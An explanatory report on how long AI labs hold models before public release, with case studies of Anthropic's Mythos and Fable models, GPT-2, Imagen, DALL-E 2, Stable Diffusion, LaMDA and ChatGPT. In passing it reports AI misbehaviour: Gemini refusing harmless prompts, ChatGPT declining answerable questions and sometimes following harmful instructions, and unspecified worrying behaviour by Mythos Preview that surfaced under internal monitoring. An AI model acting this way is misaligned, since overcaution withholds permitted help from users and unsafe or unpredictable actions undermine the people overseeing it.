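# Why AI labs take different times to turn research models into products, and what this means for how fast capabilities reach the public

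## What lies between a research model and a product

AI labs such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large AI models and sell access to them. A model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a long training run adjusts until the model can continue a text, answer a question or produce a picture. After that run, the lab still has to train the model further, then test it and do a good deal of engineering before it has a product. In the meantime, the lab may publish a paper about the model, show its best results, or let its own staff or a few partners use it, but the public cannot use it yet.

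The delay between a research model and a product can range from nothing to most of a year, and some models are never released. Anyone who judges the pace of AI by product launches therefore sees progress late, by an amount that keeps changing.

### From the end of training to general availability

Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model is a convenient example because Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, the *System Card* (2026), covers most of the steps from research model to product.

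The main training run, pretraining, teaches a language model to predict text. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so Anthropic put it through post-training, further training meant to make it useful and have it behave as the company's written description says it should. Along the way the company kept snapshots, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which shows testers what the model could do for a determined user. Such a model has no single completion date. A lab can pause training even this early. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards.

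The next stage is internal deployment, in which the lab's own staff use a model for real work before, or instead of, its release. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. It had seen early signs of unusual ability and, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening it to staff widely, to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, but *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the most worrying behaviour surfaced only later, in monitored internal use. Internal deployment is therefore partly a test, and the 24-hour review did not replace it.

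Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that models usually stay internal for weeks or months before release, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 did so for roughly six months. Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that a lab may never release a model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also count models that customers can buy as internally deployed if the lab uses them for sensitive work such as generating training data.

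The lab alone decides when internal use begins. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment.

Safety testing overlaps with this work. Anthropic ran many of its own tests on Mythos Preview and gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for manipulation, loss of human control, and help with cyberattacks and weapons. Company executives make the launch decision, informed by the outside testers' findings. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation,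 and a board committee oversees the result. (OpenAI began rewriting that framework in August 2026.) Written policy may matter less than it appears to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as the main reason for keeping it from the public, but added in a footnote that this was a judgement call, not a requirement of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks.

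An ability of that sort is dual use, meaning it helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Labs deal with this partly through misuse filters, separate systems that detect risky requests and block them or send them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how much can depend on a filter. The two have identical weights, but anyone can use Fable, which has strict filters, while only vetted users get Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic set Fable's filters with a wide margin and accepted that they would also stop some harmless work. Even so, they raised fewer false alarms than the filters on its predecessor, Fable 5, did at launch less than three months earlier. Time spent on a filter can therefore make a product less irritating as well as safer.

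The lab also has to make the model affordable to serve, which means running it to answer users' requests. It can distil the model, which means training a cheaper model on its outputs, or quantize it, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that they need less memory. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to withhold their largest models and sell distilled versions, because the originals would be uneconomical to serve and rivals could distil them. Outsiders usually see only prices, which can change separately from serving costs. Fable 5.1 matched Fable 5 on coding tests at about half the cost per task, but according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), its base price stayed at $10 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $50 per million written.

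The last stage is release, which takes two forms. In a limited release, only chosen testers, partners or customers can use the model. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. General availability means that anyone who accepts the terms and pays any fee can use the model. Access can still be withdrawn after that. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page, records that access to both models ended on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive.

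### Forms of release

A lab could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the lab controlled. Some releases don't leave the lab with that control. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table adapts this scheme to show what a lab keeps at each level.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the lab can monitor | What the lab can withdraw |
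|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a paper and chosen samples | All use, since only its staff have access | Everything |
| Staged | Wider access, or larger versions, in steps | Depends on the form of each step | Steps still to come |
| Hosted | A website or app | Accounts and requests | Access, at any time |
| API | A connection for other people's software | Accounts and requests, with limits on their rate | Access, at any time |
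| Open weights | The parameters, to download and run | Very little | Nothing |
| Fully open | Parameters, training data and code | Very little | Nothing |

Staged release doesn't quite fit the list, because it is a timetable that a lab can apply to any of the other forms. The most important difference is between API access and open weights. Once people have copies of the parameters, they can remove the safety controls, and the lab can't recall the copies if it later discovers a problem. Restricting downloads to approved researchers helps only somewhat, because researchers share copies. But outsiders with the weights can examine a model far more thoroughly than customers who can only query it. Even when a lab hosts the model, Solaiman notes, attackers can do damage just by querying it.

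### Release lag and holding time

Two measures of delay are useful. Release lag is the time from a model's first public demonstration to its general availability. Holding time runs from its first internal deployment to its general availability.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The release came 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 105 days after its first internal use, so the delay is two-thirds longer when measured from internal use.

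The lag also depends on which model is counted. Anthropic had said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so strictly speaking that model has no release lag to measure. Fable 5 was a new model, and its lag is zero because Anthropic unveiled and released it on the same day. The figures of 63 and 105 days measure how long the public waited for a level of capability, which is usually more interesting than the lag for a single model.

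Holding time is the better guide to what a lab had and when, but outsiders often cannot calculate it, and labs are under little pressure to publish the dates. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on what they disclose, including release stages. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The questions and the set of companies also changed, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but those changes less easily explain why the 2025 score is so low.

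### Why a lab waits or hurries

Six factors often affect how long a lab takes to release a model. The model can cost too much to run at a price people will pay. A lab that fears misuse may hold a model back until its filters are ready. Doubts about the model's behaviour, from embarrassing errors to reckless actions on a user's computer, call for more training or tests. A lab with an existing business may have customers and a reputation to lose from a bad launch, or a profitable product that the new one would undercut. Rivals usually speed up a release, because another model good enough for the same purpose takes customers and makes holding back look pointless. However, Delaney and colleagues expect some labs to withhold models that speed up AI research, so as not to help competitors. Laws and governments can add tests and paperwork before a launch or order a halt after it.

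A lab has an interest in citing whichever of these reasons makes it look best. Its stated reason is evidence of why a release took as long as it did, but so are the timing of the release and what competitors were doing that month.

### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

The argument over whether to withhold a language model dates to February 2019 and OpenAI's GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, had learned to predict the next word from eight million web pages, and could write several coherent paragraphs on a given theme. OpenAI introduced it on 14 February in the post *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but declined to release the full model. The company feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a paper and a much smaller version instead.

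OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, and that some saw nothing special in the model and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

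The February post gave no timetable beyond a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May the company described what it called staged release, in which it would publish a family of models in order of size and watch for harm between steps. The version with 124 million parameters had come out in February. One with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) confirms the November date. The release lag for the full model was 264 days.

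OpenAI used the time to share the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research institutions under legal agreements. A Cornell team found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and OpenAI said this result made it more cautious. The team later asked people to rate the credibility of text from each size of the model. The average ratings were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI counted the small difference between the last two as a reason to finish the release.

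Other findings pointed the opposite way. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI had earlier said a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. High accuracy matters because a detector that wrongly flags one genuine article in twenty will flag 50,000 in a million.

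In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's full account of the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe watching public forums for signs of misuse. They found some talk of it, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no sign of anyone carrying it out on a large scale. This is decent evidence about amateurs and spammers but poor evidence about governments and organised criminals, who, as the researchers concede, do not plan in public.

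It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented anything. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two students had published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. By November other developers had already released larger language models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule to give developers an example of a complete staged release, so by the end the delay served to demonstrate the process at least as much as to prevent harm.

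Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the process had given OpenAI the confidence to publish. They asked the field for better ways to weigh benefit against harm before publication, shared arrangements that let outsiders study unreleased models, and channels of communication between labs. They wanted these channels because they had been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with their copies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that early testers have a reason to keep quiet about unflattering results, because the lab that chooses them can also drop them. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access.

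In her later survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman found that restricted access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for the most powerful models from large companies. GPT-2 may have set an example, but models were also getting bigger, and more of them came from companies with products to protect.

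## Image generators in 2022: Google withholds Imagen while others release

OpenAI had to decide how widely to release GPT-2. In 2022, several labs faced the same decision about text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI admitted people to DALL-E 2 in batches. Midjourney, a small independent company, opened a subscription service on the chat platform Discord. The start-up Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion. Google published papers about two models, Imagen and Parti, but did not release either to the public.

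The image generators of 2022 are the closest thing to a natural experiment on why labs take different times to release their models. Models of similar ability appeared within months of one another, but Google withheld Imagen while other labs released theirs. Google was also much larger than the others and had a search business to protect, so it is easier to rule out some explanations for its delay than to prove one.

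### How long each lab took

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, and its researchers described the method that month in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then added about 1,000 people a week. It then invited a million people to a paid beta. OpenAI's later timeline puts the beta in June, but the announcement, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), is dated 20 July. The company removed the waiting list on 28 September, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) confirms that date.

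Midjourney opened to the public in July. Its chief executive, David Holz, first gave everyone access for 24 hours, writing, "We don't know if our servers are ready, but we're ready to find out," as Vice reported. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August and to the public on 22 August, according to TokenizedHQ's chronology. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) also gives 22 August as the public release date.

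Google took longer to offer its image generators to the public. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Imagen on 23 May 2022, and *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Parti in June. On 2 November, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Imagen was "coming soon" to AI Test Kitchen, the company's app for trying out experimental AI, according to PetaPixel's *Google Shows Off Longer and More Coherent AI-Generated Videos* (2022). Users would get only two demonstrations, which 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022) describes: City Dreamer, in which they could design a city, and Wobble, in which they could design a monster and make it dance.

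In 2023 Google began selling Imagen to businesses through Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models. On 18 July, *Google Cloud expands availability of enterprise-ready generative AI* (Barkley, 2023) described Imagen as "generally available with an allowlist", which meant that customers needed approval through a sales representative. Cloud companies tend to call a product generally available when they consider it finished and will support it, even if they restrict who may buy it. Google Cloud listed Imagen 2 under general availability on 13 December, and two days later PetaPixel's *Google’s Latest AI Image Generator Does Text and Logos Too* (2023) reported that customers still needed special approval.

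On 12 October 2023, Google began offering selected American users an experimental version of Search that could make images (Hughes, 2023, *Google Brings Generative AI to Search*). It released Imagen 2 widely on 1 February 2024, in its chatbot Bard, in English and in most countries, and in a new tool called ImageFX (Google, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*). *Google powers up Bard with Gemini Pro and releases new AI tools* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) confirms the date.

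| Model | Lab | First shown | Limited release | General availability | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | 6 April 2022 | 200 people at first; a million invitations from 20 July 2022 | 28 September 2022 | 175 days |
| Imagen | Google | 23 May 2022 | Two demonstrations announced 2 November 2022; approved cloud customers from 2023 | 1 February 2024, as Imagen 2 | 619 days |
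| Parti | Google | June 2022 | None | None | Not measurable |
| Midjourney | Midjourney | Early 2022 | Private beta | July 2022 | A few months |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI | 10 August 2022 | Researchers, from 10 August 2022 | 22 August 2022, with open weights | 12 days |

Google took three and a half times as long as OpenAI. Google's 619 days run from the first Imagen to the release of its successor, so they measure how long the public waited for a capability. They also leave out Duet AI, a paid addition to Google's office software that made pictures in Slides and Meet during 2023. Counting it would shorten the figure by some months but still leave Google far behind.

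The 12-day figure for Stable Diffusion makes Stability AI look faster than it was. The model built on latent diffusion, a published technique that Google's researchers had already tested against Imagen in May. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day when the company released the model to researchers.

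### How good Imagen was

Poor quality doesn't explain why Google withheld Imagen. Imagen uses a language model trained only on text to turn a description into numbers that represent its meaning. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture of 64 by 64 pixels emerges. Two more models enlarge that picture to 1,024 by 1,024. Saharia and colleagues found that increasing the size of the language model improved the results much more than increasing the size of the diffusion model.

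The standard automatic test at the time used COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Researchers had a model generate images for 30,000 of the captions, then calculated how much the images as a group differed statistically from the real photographs. The result is called the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and lower is better. Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39. Parti, which generates an image as a sequence of coded pieces, much as a language model generates a sentence from words, scored 7.23.

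Saharia and colleagues acknowledged that FID does not fully match what people see as quality, so they also asked human raters. When asked whether a real photograph or an Imagen picture looked more real, the raters chose Imagen about 39% of the time; 50% would have meant they could not tell the difference. They also rated how well the pictures fitted their captions, giving Imagen 91.4 out of 100 and the photographs 91.9.

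To compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 and other models, the team wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. Some prompts called for particular colours, numbers of objects or positions, and others for written words or unlikely combinations. Raters saw eight pictures from each of two models and said which set they preferred, or that they had no preference. They clearly favoured Imagen over DALL-E 2 for both realism and fit to the prompt. The Decoder's *Imagen* gives the example of the prompt "A panda making latte art", for which Imagen drew a panda pouring milk in three of four pictures, while DALL-E 2 drew a panda's face in the foam in all four.

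Google's researchers designed DrawBench and ran the comparison, which is a reason to discount the size of Imagen's lead, though they used random samples of Imagen's output rather than its best pictures. Google would not have needed a lead to launch a product. OpenAI began charging for DALL-E 2 two months after the Imagen paper, and people paid, so a model that was only as good would have been good enough to sell.

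Imagen was worse at drawing people than at drawing other things, a weakness that mattered for a product. Raters preferred its pictures to real photographs about 39% of the time, and this rose to about 44% when the team removed every prompt that mentioned people.

### Google's stated reasons

Google cited concerns about misuse, training data and bias, rather than commercial reasons, for withholding Imagen. Google Research's *Imagen* page explains these concerns briefly, and the paper covers them at greater length.

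Saharia and colleagues said one reason they released neither Imagen's code nor a public demonstration was that people could use the model for harassment and to spread misinformation. They promised to look for a way to let outsiders examine it without "unrestricted open-access". In the Parti paper, Yu and colleagues added that generated pictures were already good enough to pass for photographs. They wrote that an invisible watermark could help people trace a fake to its source but would not undo the harm to someone whose likeness had been copied without consent.

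The training data was a more specific problem. Google had trained Imagen on about 460 million of its own captioned images and about 400 million more from LAION-400M, a public collection taken from the web. An audit by Abeba Birhane and colleagues had found pornography, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes in LAION-400M. Saharia and colleagues wrote that this finding was part of why they judged Imagen unsuitable for public use. Google had carefully filtered the main training data for Parti, but then trained the model further on LAION-400M. This improved Parti's performance but also led it to produce sexual or otherwise unsuitable images in some contexts.

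Small internal tests showed that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and assign professions according to Western gender stereotypes. Yu and colleagues noticed that Parti responded to prompts about wedding clothes with stereotypically female, Western outfits. They said that nobody should use Parti to make images of people, and their own experiments often used animals as the main subjects.

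Google gave these detailed reasons when it published the Imagen paper, before anyone could accuse it of falling behind. But the paper also suggests a simpler explanation, because it describes the model as a test bed for research and considers products for end users largely out of scope. A team that planned to launch a product would probably have avoided a data set with LAION-400M's reputation, or cleaned it first. Some of the delay was therefore settled before Google decided whether to release Imagen, because it had built a research model and would still need to do much of the product work.

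### The same risks at OpenAI and Stability AI

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 raised similar concerns about bias and misuse, which the company tried to reduce while people used the model. OpenAI removed the most explicit images from the training data. By July 2022, DALL-E 2 rejected uploaded images containing realistic faces and requests for public figures, and OpenAI had made its filters against violent, sexual and political images more accurate. To reduce bias, the company added a correction outside the model. When a prompt such as "CEO" described a person without specifying race or gender, the system adjusted it so that the results would better reflect the diversity of the world's population.

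In September, OpenAI argued that early use had made wider release possible, because what it learned from real users led to stronger filters and new ways to detect misuse. The company was selling the product, so it had an interest in saying this, but the order of events fits its account. The early groups were small enough for staff to watch, and The Decoder reported that after three million images only a fraction had broken OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages, but this time it widened access by adding users instead of releasing larger models.

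In its case for release, Stability AI wrote of "democratizing image generation" and wanted both researchers and the public to be able to run the model on consumer hardware. Its partners stressed scientific access. The released version needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a good gaming computer could run it. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing".

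Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two precautions: a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier, on by default, that removes unwanted images. Users could easily adjust the classifier, and neither measure could stop someone determined to get round it. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported worries about this before the public launch, particularly about fake images of public figures, which DALL-E 2 blocked.

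Stability AI trained its model on pictures chosen for their likely beauty from LAION-5B, the much larger successor to the LAION-400M dataset Google had used. The two companies drew opposite conclusions about releasing models trained on such data, and later evidence favoured Google's. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse.

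### Whether the stated reasons explain the delay

Google's later conduct broadly fits the concerns its researchers had written about, which suggests those concerns were sincere. City Dreamer and Wobble let people make buildings and monsters, avoiding the faces, public figures and professions that had worried the Imagen team. Gizmodo called these "extremely limited use cases". Google then chose business customers it could vet. When it opened Imagen 2 to the public, it added filters against violent, offensive and sexual images, blocked pictures of named people, and put an invisible watermark in every image from its consumer products.

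Serving cost seems a weak alternative explanation for withholding Imagen. Its main components had about 7.6 billion parameters in total, more than half of them in the language model, which runs only once per prompt. Imagen also saves computation by generating a small image and then enlarging it. OpenAI was selling extra images at $15 for 460, or about three cents each, and Midjourney, a far smaller company, offered 200 a month for $10. These prices may not reflect what the images cost to produce, and Parti, at 20 billion parameters, would have been more expensive to run. Still, Google designs its own AI chips and could surely have afforded a trial with a few thousand users.

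Google's stated reasons supported a cautious form of release more than they supported no release. The risks of "unrestricted open-access" are a good argument against publishing the weights, but a weaker one against a hosted service with filters and a waiting list, which OpenAI was already running when the Imagen paper came out. Google's planned safeguards for Parti, including filters on prompts and finished images, closely resembled what OpenAI had in place by July 2022. OpenAI went from preview to open access in under six months, while Google took 20 months to reach a comparable point.

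Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain all of that difference. A likelier explanation, though this is an inference, is that Google had more to lose from an offensive picture and less to gain from a new product. Google already had billions of users, whereas OpenAI needed customers, and newspapers would have put Google's name in headlines about such a picture.

Competition did not speed up Google's releases at first. In October 2022, when Stable Diffusion was already on thousands of private computers, Google presented a text-to-video model called Imagen Video and withheld it too, as The Decoder reported. Google began commercial releases only in 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had put the whole company under pressure.

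### Harms after the open release

The best-documented harms of open image models are sexual. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the roughly 11,000 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed to make such images and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

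Adults are targets too. In 2025, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 public add-ons that adapt an open image model to depict a particular person. The add-ons had nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022, and about 96% depicted women. They worked with Stable Diffusion or with Flux, a later open model, and their makers needed as few as 20 photographs of the victim.

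Neither figure measures how many people were harmed. A download may lead to no images or to thousands, and the forum count covers one site for one month. Stability AI also shouldn't be blamed for the whole total, because other groups were working on open models and one of them would probably have released something similar before long. But the harm does depend on access to the weights, because people made these add-ons by training the model further on their own machines, which customers of a hosted service can't do unless the company lets them.

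This gives some support to both sides of the 2022 argument. Google's researchers had warned about reproducing a person's likeness without consent, and this became a common use of open models. But the danger came from open release, and Google could have offered a product without releasing its model openly.

### What the wait prevented, and what it cost

Stable Diffusion became public 91 days after the Imagen paper. During those three months, Google kept a strong model out of general use while DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list. For the other 528 days, or 85% of the wait for Imagen, anyone with a suitable graphics card could run a good enough substitute with its filter switched off, so people who wanted to make abusive pictures had little need for Imagen.

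Withholding Imagen may still have prevented some harm. Imagen's images were probably more realistic than those of the first Stable Diffusion, and a free tool inside a Google product would have reached many people who would never install a model themselves. No one has measured the harm those people might have done, but with a filtered service it would probably have been small compared with what people were already doing with open weights. The extra harm could have been considerable if Google had published Imagen's weights.

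Google's papers also helped other developers build image generators like the one it withheld. When Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion, it credited insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen, among other work. It is unclear how much it took from Imagen, but any competitor could read and use the Imagen paper's finding that a better language model improves pictures more efficiently than a bigger image model does. Withholding a model while publishing its method delays public access to one lab's version but does little to slow the field.

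Google's disadvantage from withholding Imagen is easiest to see in user numbers. When OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in September 2022, more than 1.5 million people were using it to make over two million images a day. By 3 November, one day after Google promised Imagen demos for generating cities and monsters, three million people were making four million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Developers could now also build the model into their own products. Stability AI raised $101 million in October.

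Recognition went to the models that people could try. Analytics India Magazine's *Text-to-Image is All the Rage. So Why Aren’t We Talking About Imagen?* observed in 2022 that Imagen had beaten its rivals in tests but was far less popular than any of them. Google also gave up the chance to learn from ordinary users, which OpenAI considered the main benefit of its gradual approach. It is harder to say how much money the delay cost Google. Image generation was a small business in 2022, and there is no sign that it took customers from Google Search.

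### Gemini's pictures of people, and Google's releases since

Google's fear of embarrassment proved justified soon after it released a product. It added Imagen 2 to Bard and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. Users soon found that when they asked for German soldiers of the Second World War, Gemini would draw Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. On 22 February 2024, three weeks after adding Imagen 2, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

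Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. In 2022 Google's researchers had worried about the opposite error, drawing too many people with light skin, and the attempt to correct that bias caused the new failure. OpenAI's correction of July 2022 had a similar aim. Such corrections are hard to get right because a prompt can imply race without mentioning it, as most readers would assume "a German soldier in 1943" does.

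So the risk was real, but the episode is poor evidence that waiting reduces it. Google had taken 20 months and, by its own account, tested Imagen 2 extensively with people who tried to provoke bad outputs. The public still found the fault within three weeks. A gradual release like OpenAI's might have exposed it among a few thousand users, with much less damage to Google's reputation. Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people about six months later with a new model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers.

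Google has released image models much more readily since then. In June 2025 it offered developers a paid preview of Imagen 4, with limited free testing (Fortin, Vernade and Odoom, 2025, *Imagen 4 is now available in the Gemini API*). Its main image models are now the Nano Banana family, built on Gemini. Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite for Faster AI Images*, reported the release of a faster and cheaper version for people who need many images. Around that time, the menu on Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana 2 Lite* page still listed Imagen as a separate model, but by November 2026 the menu on its *Nano Banana* page no longer did.

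Google also has an image app, Google Pics. It had been open to all eligible users for more than two months when Gangwar (2026) described its latest upgrade in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*. Google began moving the app to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November 2026 and allowed three days for the update to reach everyone.

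## Chatbots before and after ChatGPT: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike Imagen, chatbots threatened much of Google's income, because people ask them questions they would otherwise type into a search engine, and Google earns most of its money from the advertisements beside search results. Google described a capable chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but opened one to the public only after ChatGPT had become famous. Anthropic also had a chatbot, Claude, in 2022, and held it back for reasons unrelated to search.

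### Meena and LaMDA

Google's chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. Google first described it, under the name Meena, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). The researchers asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since a vague reply can make sense in many conversations. Chatbots with more sensible replies also seemed more human, with a nearly perfect correlation.

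Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, from March 2023, describes what happened next, largely from accounts by current and former employees. Meena's developers wanted to give outsiders limited access, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. Some employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

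Noam Shazeer joined De Freitas. He had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. On 18 May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations at the company's annual conference, in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and to offer a public demonstration. Google tested LaMDA inside Assistant but would not open it to the public. Both men left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbots the following year.

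Google had technical reasons for caution. *LaMDA* (2022), a research paper on models with up to 137 billion parameters, reports that making the model larger improved its conversation but did less for its safety and accuracy. The researchers made it safer by having it write several candidate replies and filtering them with a classifier trained on a small number of human judgements. They made it more accurate by letting it consult a search system, a calculator and a translator. By January 2022, Google had partial remedies for the faults it was worried about.

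Google may have come close to launching LaMDA that spring. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired him and rejected his claims about the model, so his account of the plan needs some caution. In August, Google let people use LaMDA in its AI Test Kitchen app, but only in set scenarios, as Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* describes. Google chose the same format for Imagen three months later.

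### ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked the model's alternative replies. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores as the reward in further training. OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and opened it to the public the same day, so its release lag was zero, although the underlying model was most of a year old.

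The announcement listed the faults that worried Google. ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded right. OpenAI said this was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to draw on, and because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT also sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI added a filter for unsafe content, which it expected to make mistakes, and asked users to report problems.

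Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to become popular so quickly. Willison (2023) quotes an account of the launch in which employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

### What Google's leaders feared

On 5 December 2022 James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, told a conference that AI brought an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". He mentioned lost jobs, technology that doesn't work as expected, and deliberate misuse (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). These were general worries that he could have voiced before ChatGPT.

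That month, Google staff asked at a company meeting whether Google was losing ground to less cautious start-ups. Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led the AI division, replied that Google had more to lose than a small company, because people might stop trusting its other products if its chatbot gave made-up or abusive answers. Dean said he wanted language models to feature prominently in real products, but that it was "super important we get this right". Gizmodo took these remarks from a CNBC report.

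The argument is reasonable. Someone who catches ChatGPT inventing a fact will think less of ChatGPT, but someone who catches Google's chatbot doing it may start to doubt Google Search. But this concerns Google's interests, since an invented fact misleads users equally whichever company made the chatbot.

Pichai still defended the decision in October 2025. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said the chatbot had many problems and people would not have accepted it from Google. He credited OpenAI for going first, but thought Google would probably have launched its own "a few months down the line". He also recalled being excited by ChatGPT, because "the window had shifted".

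Google co-founder Sergey Brin criticized the company more harshly two months later. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford University, Brin (2025) said Google had "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously enough after its researchers published the design in 2017, and by investing too little in computing power to build larger models. He said Google had also been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

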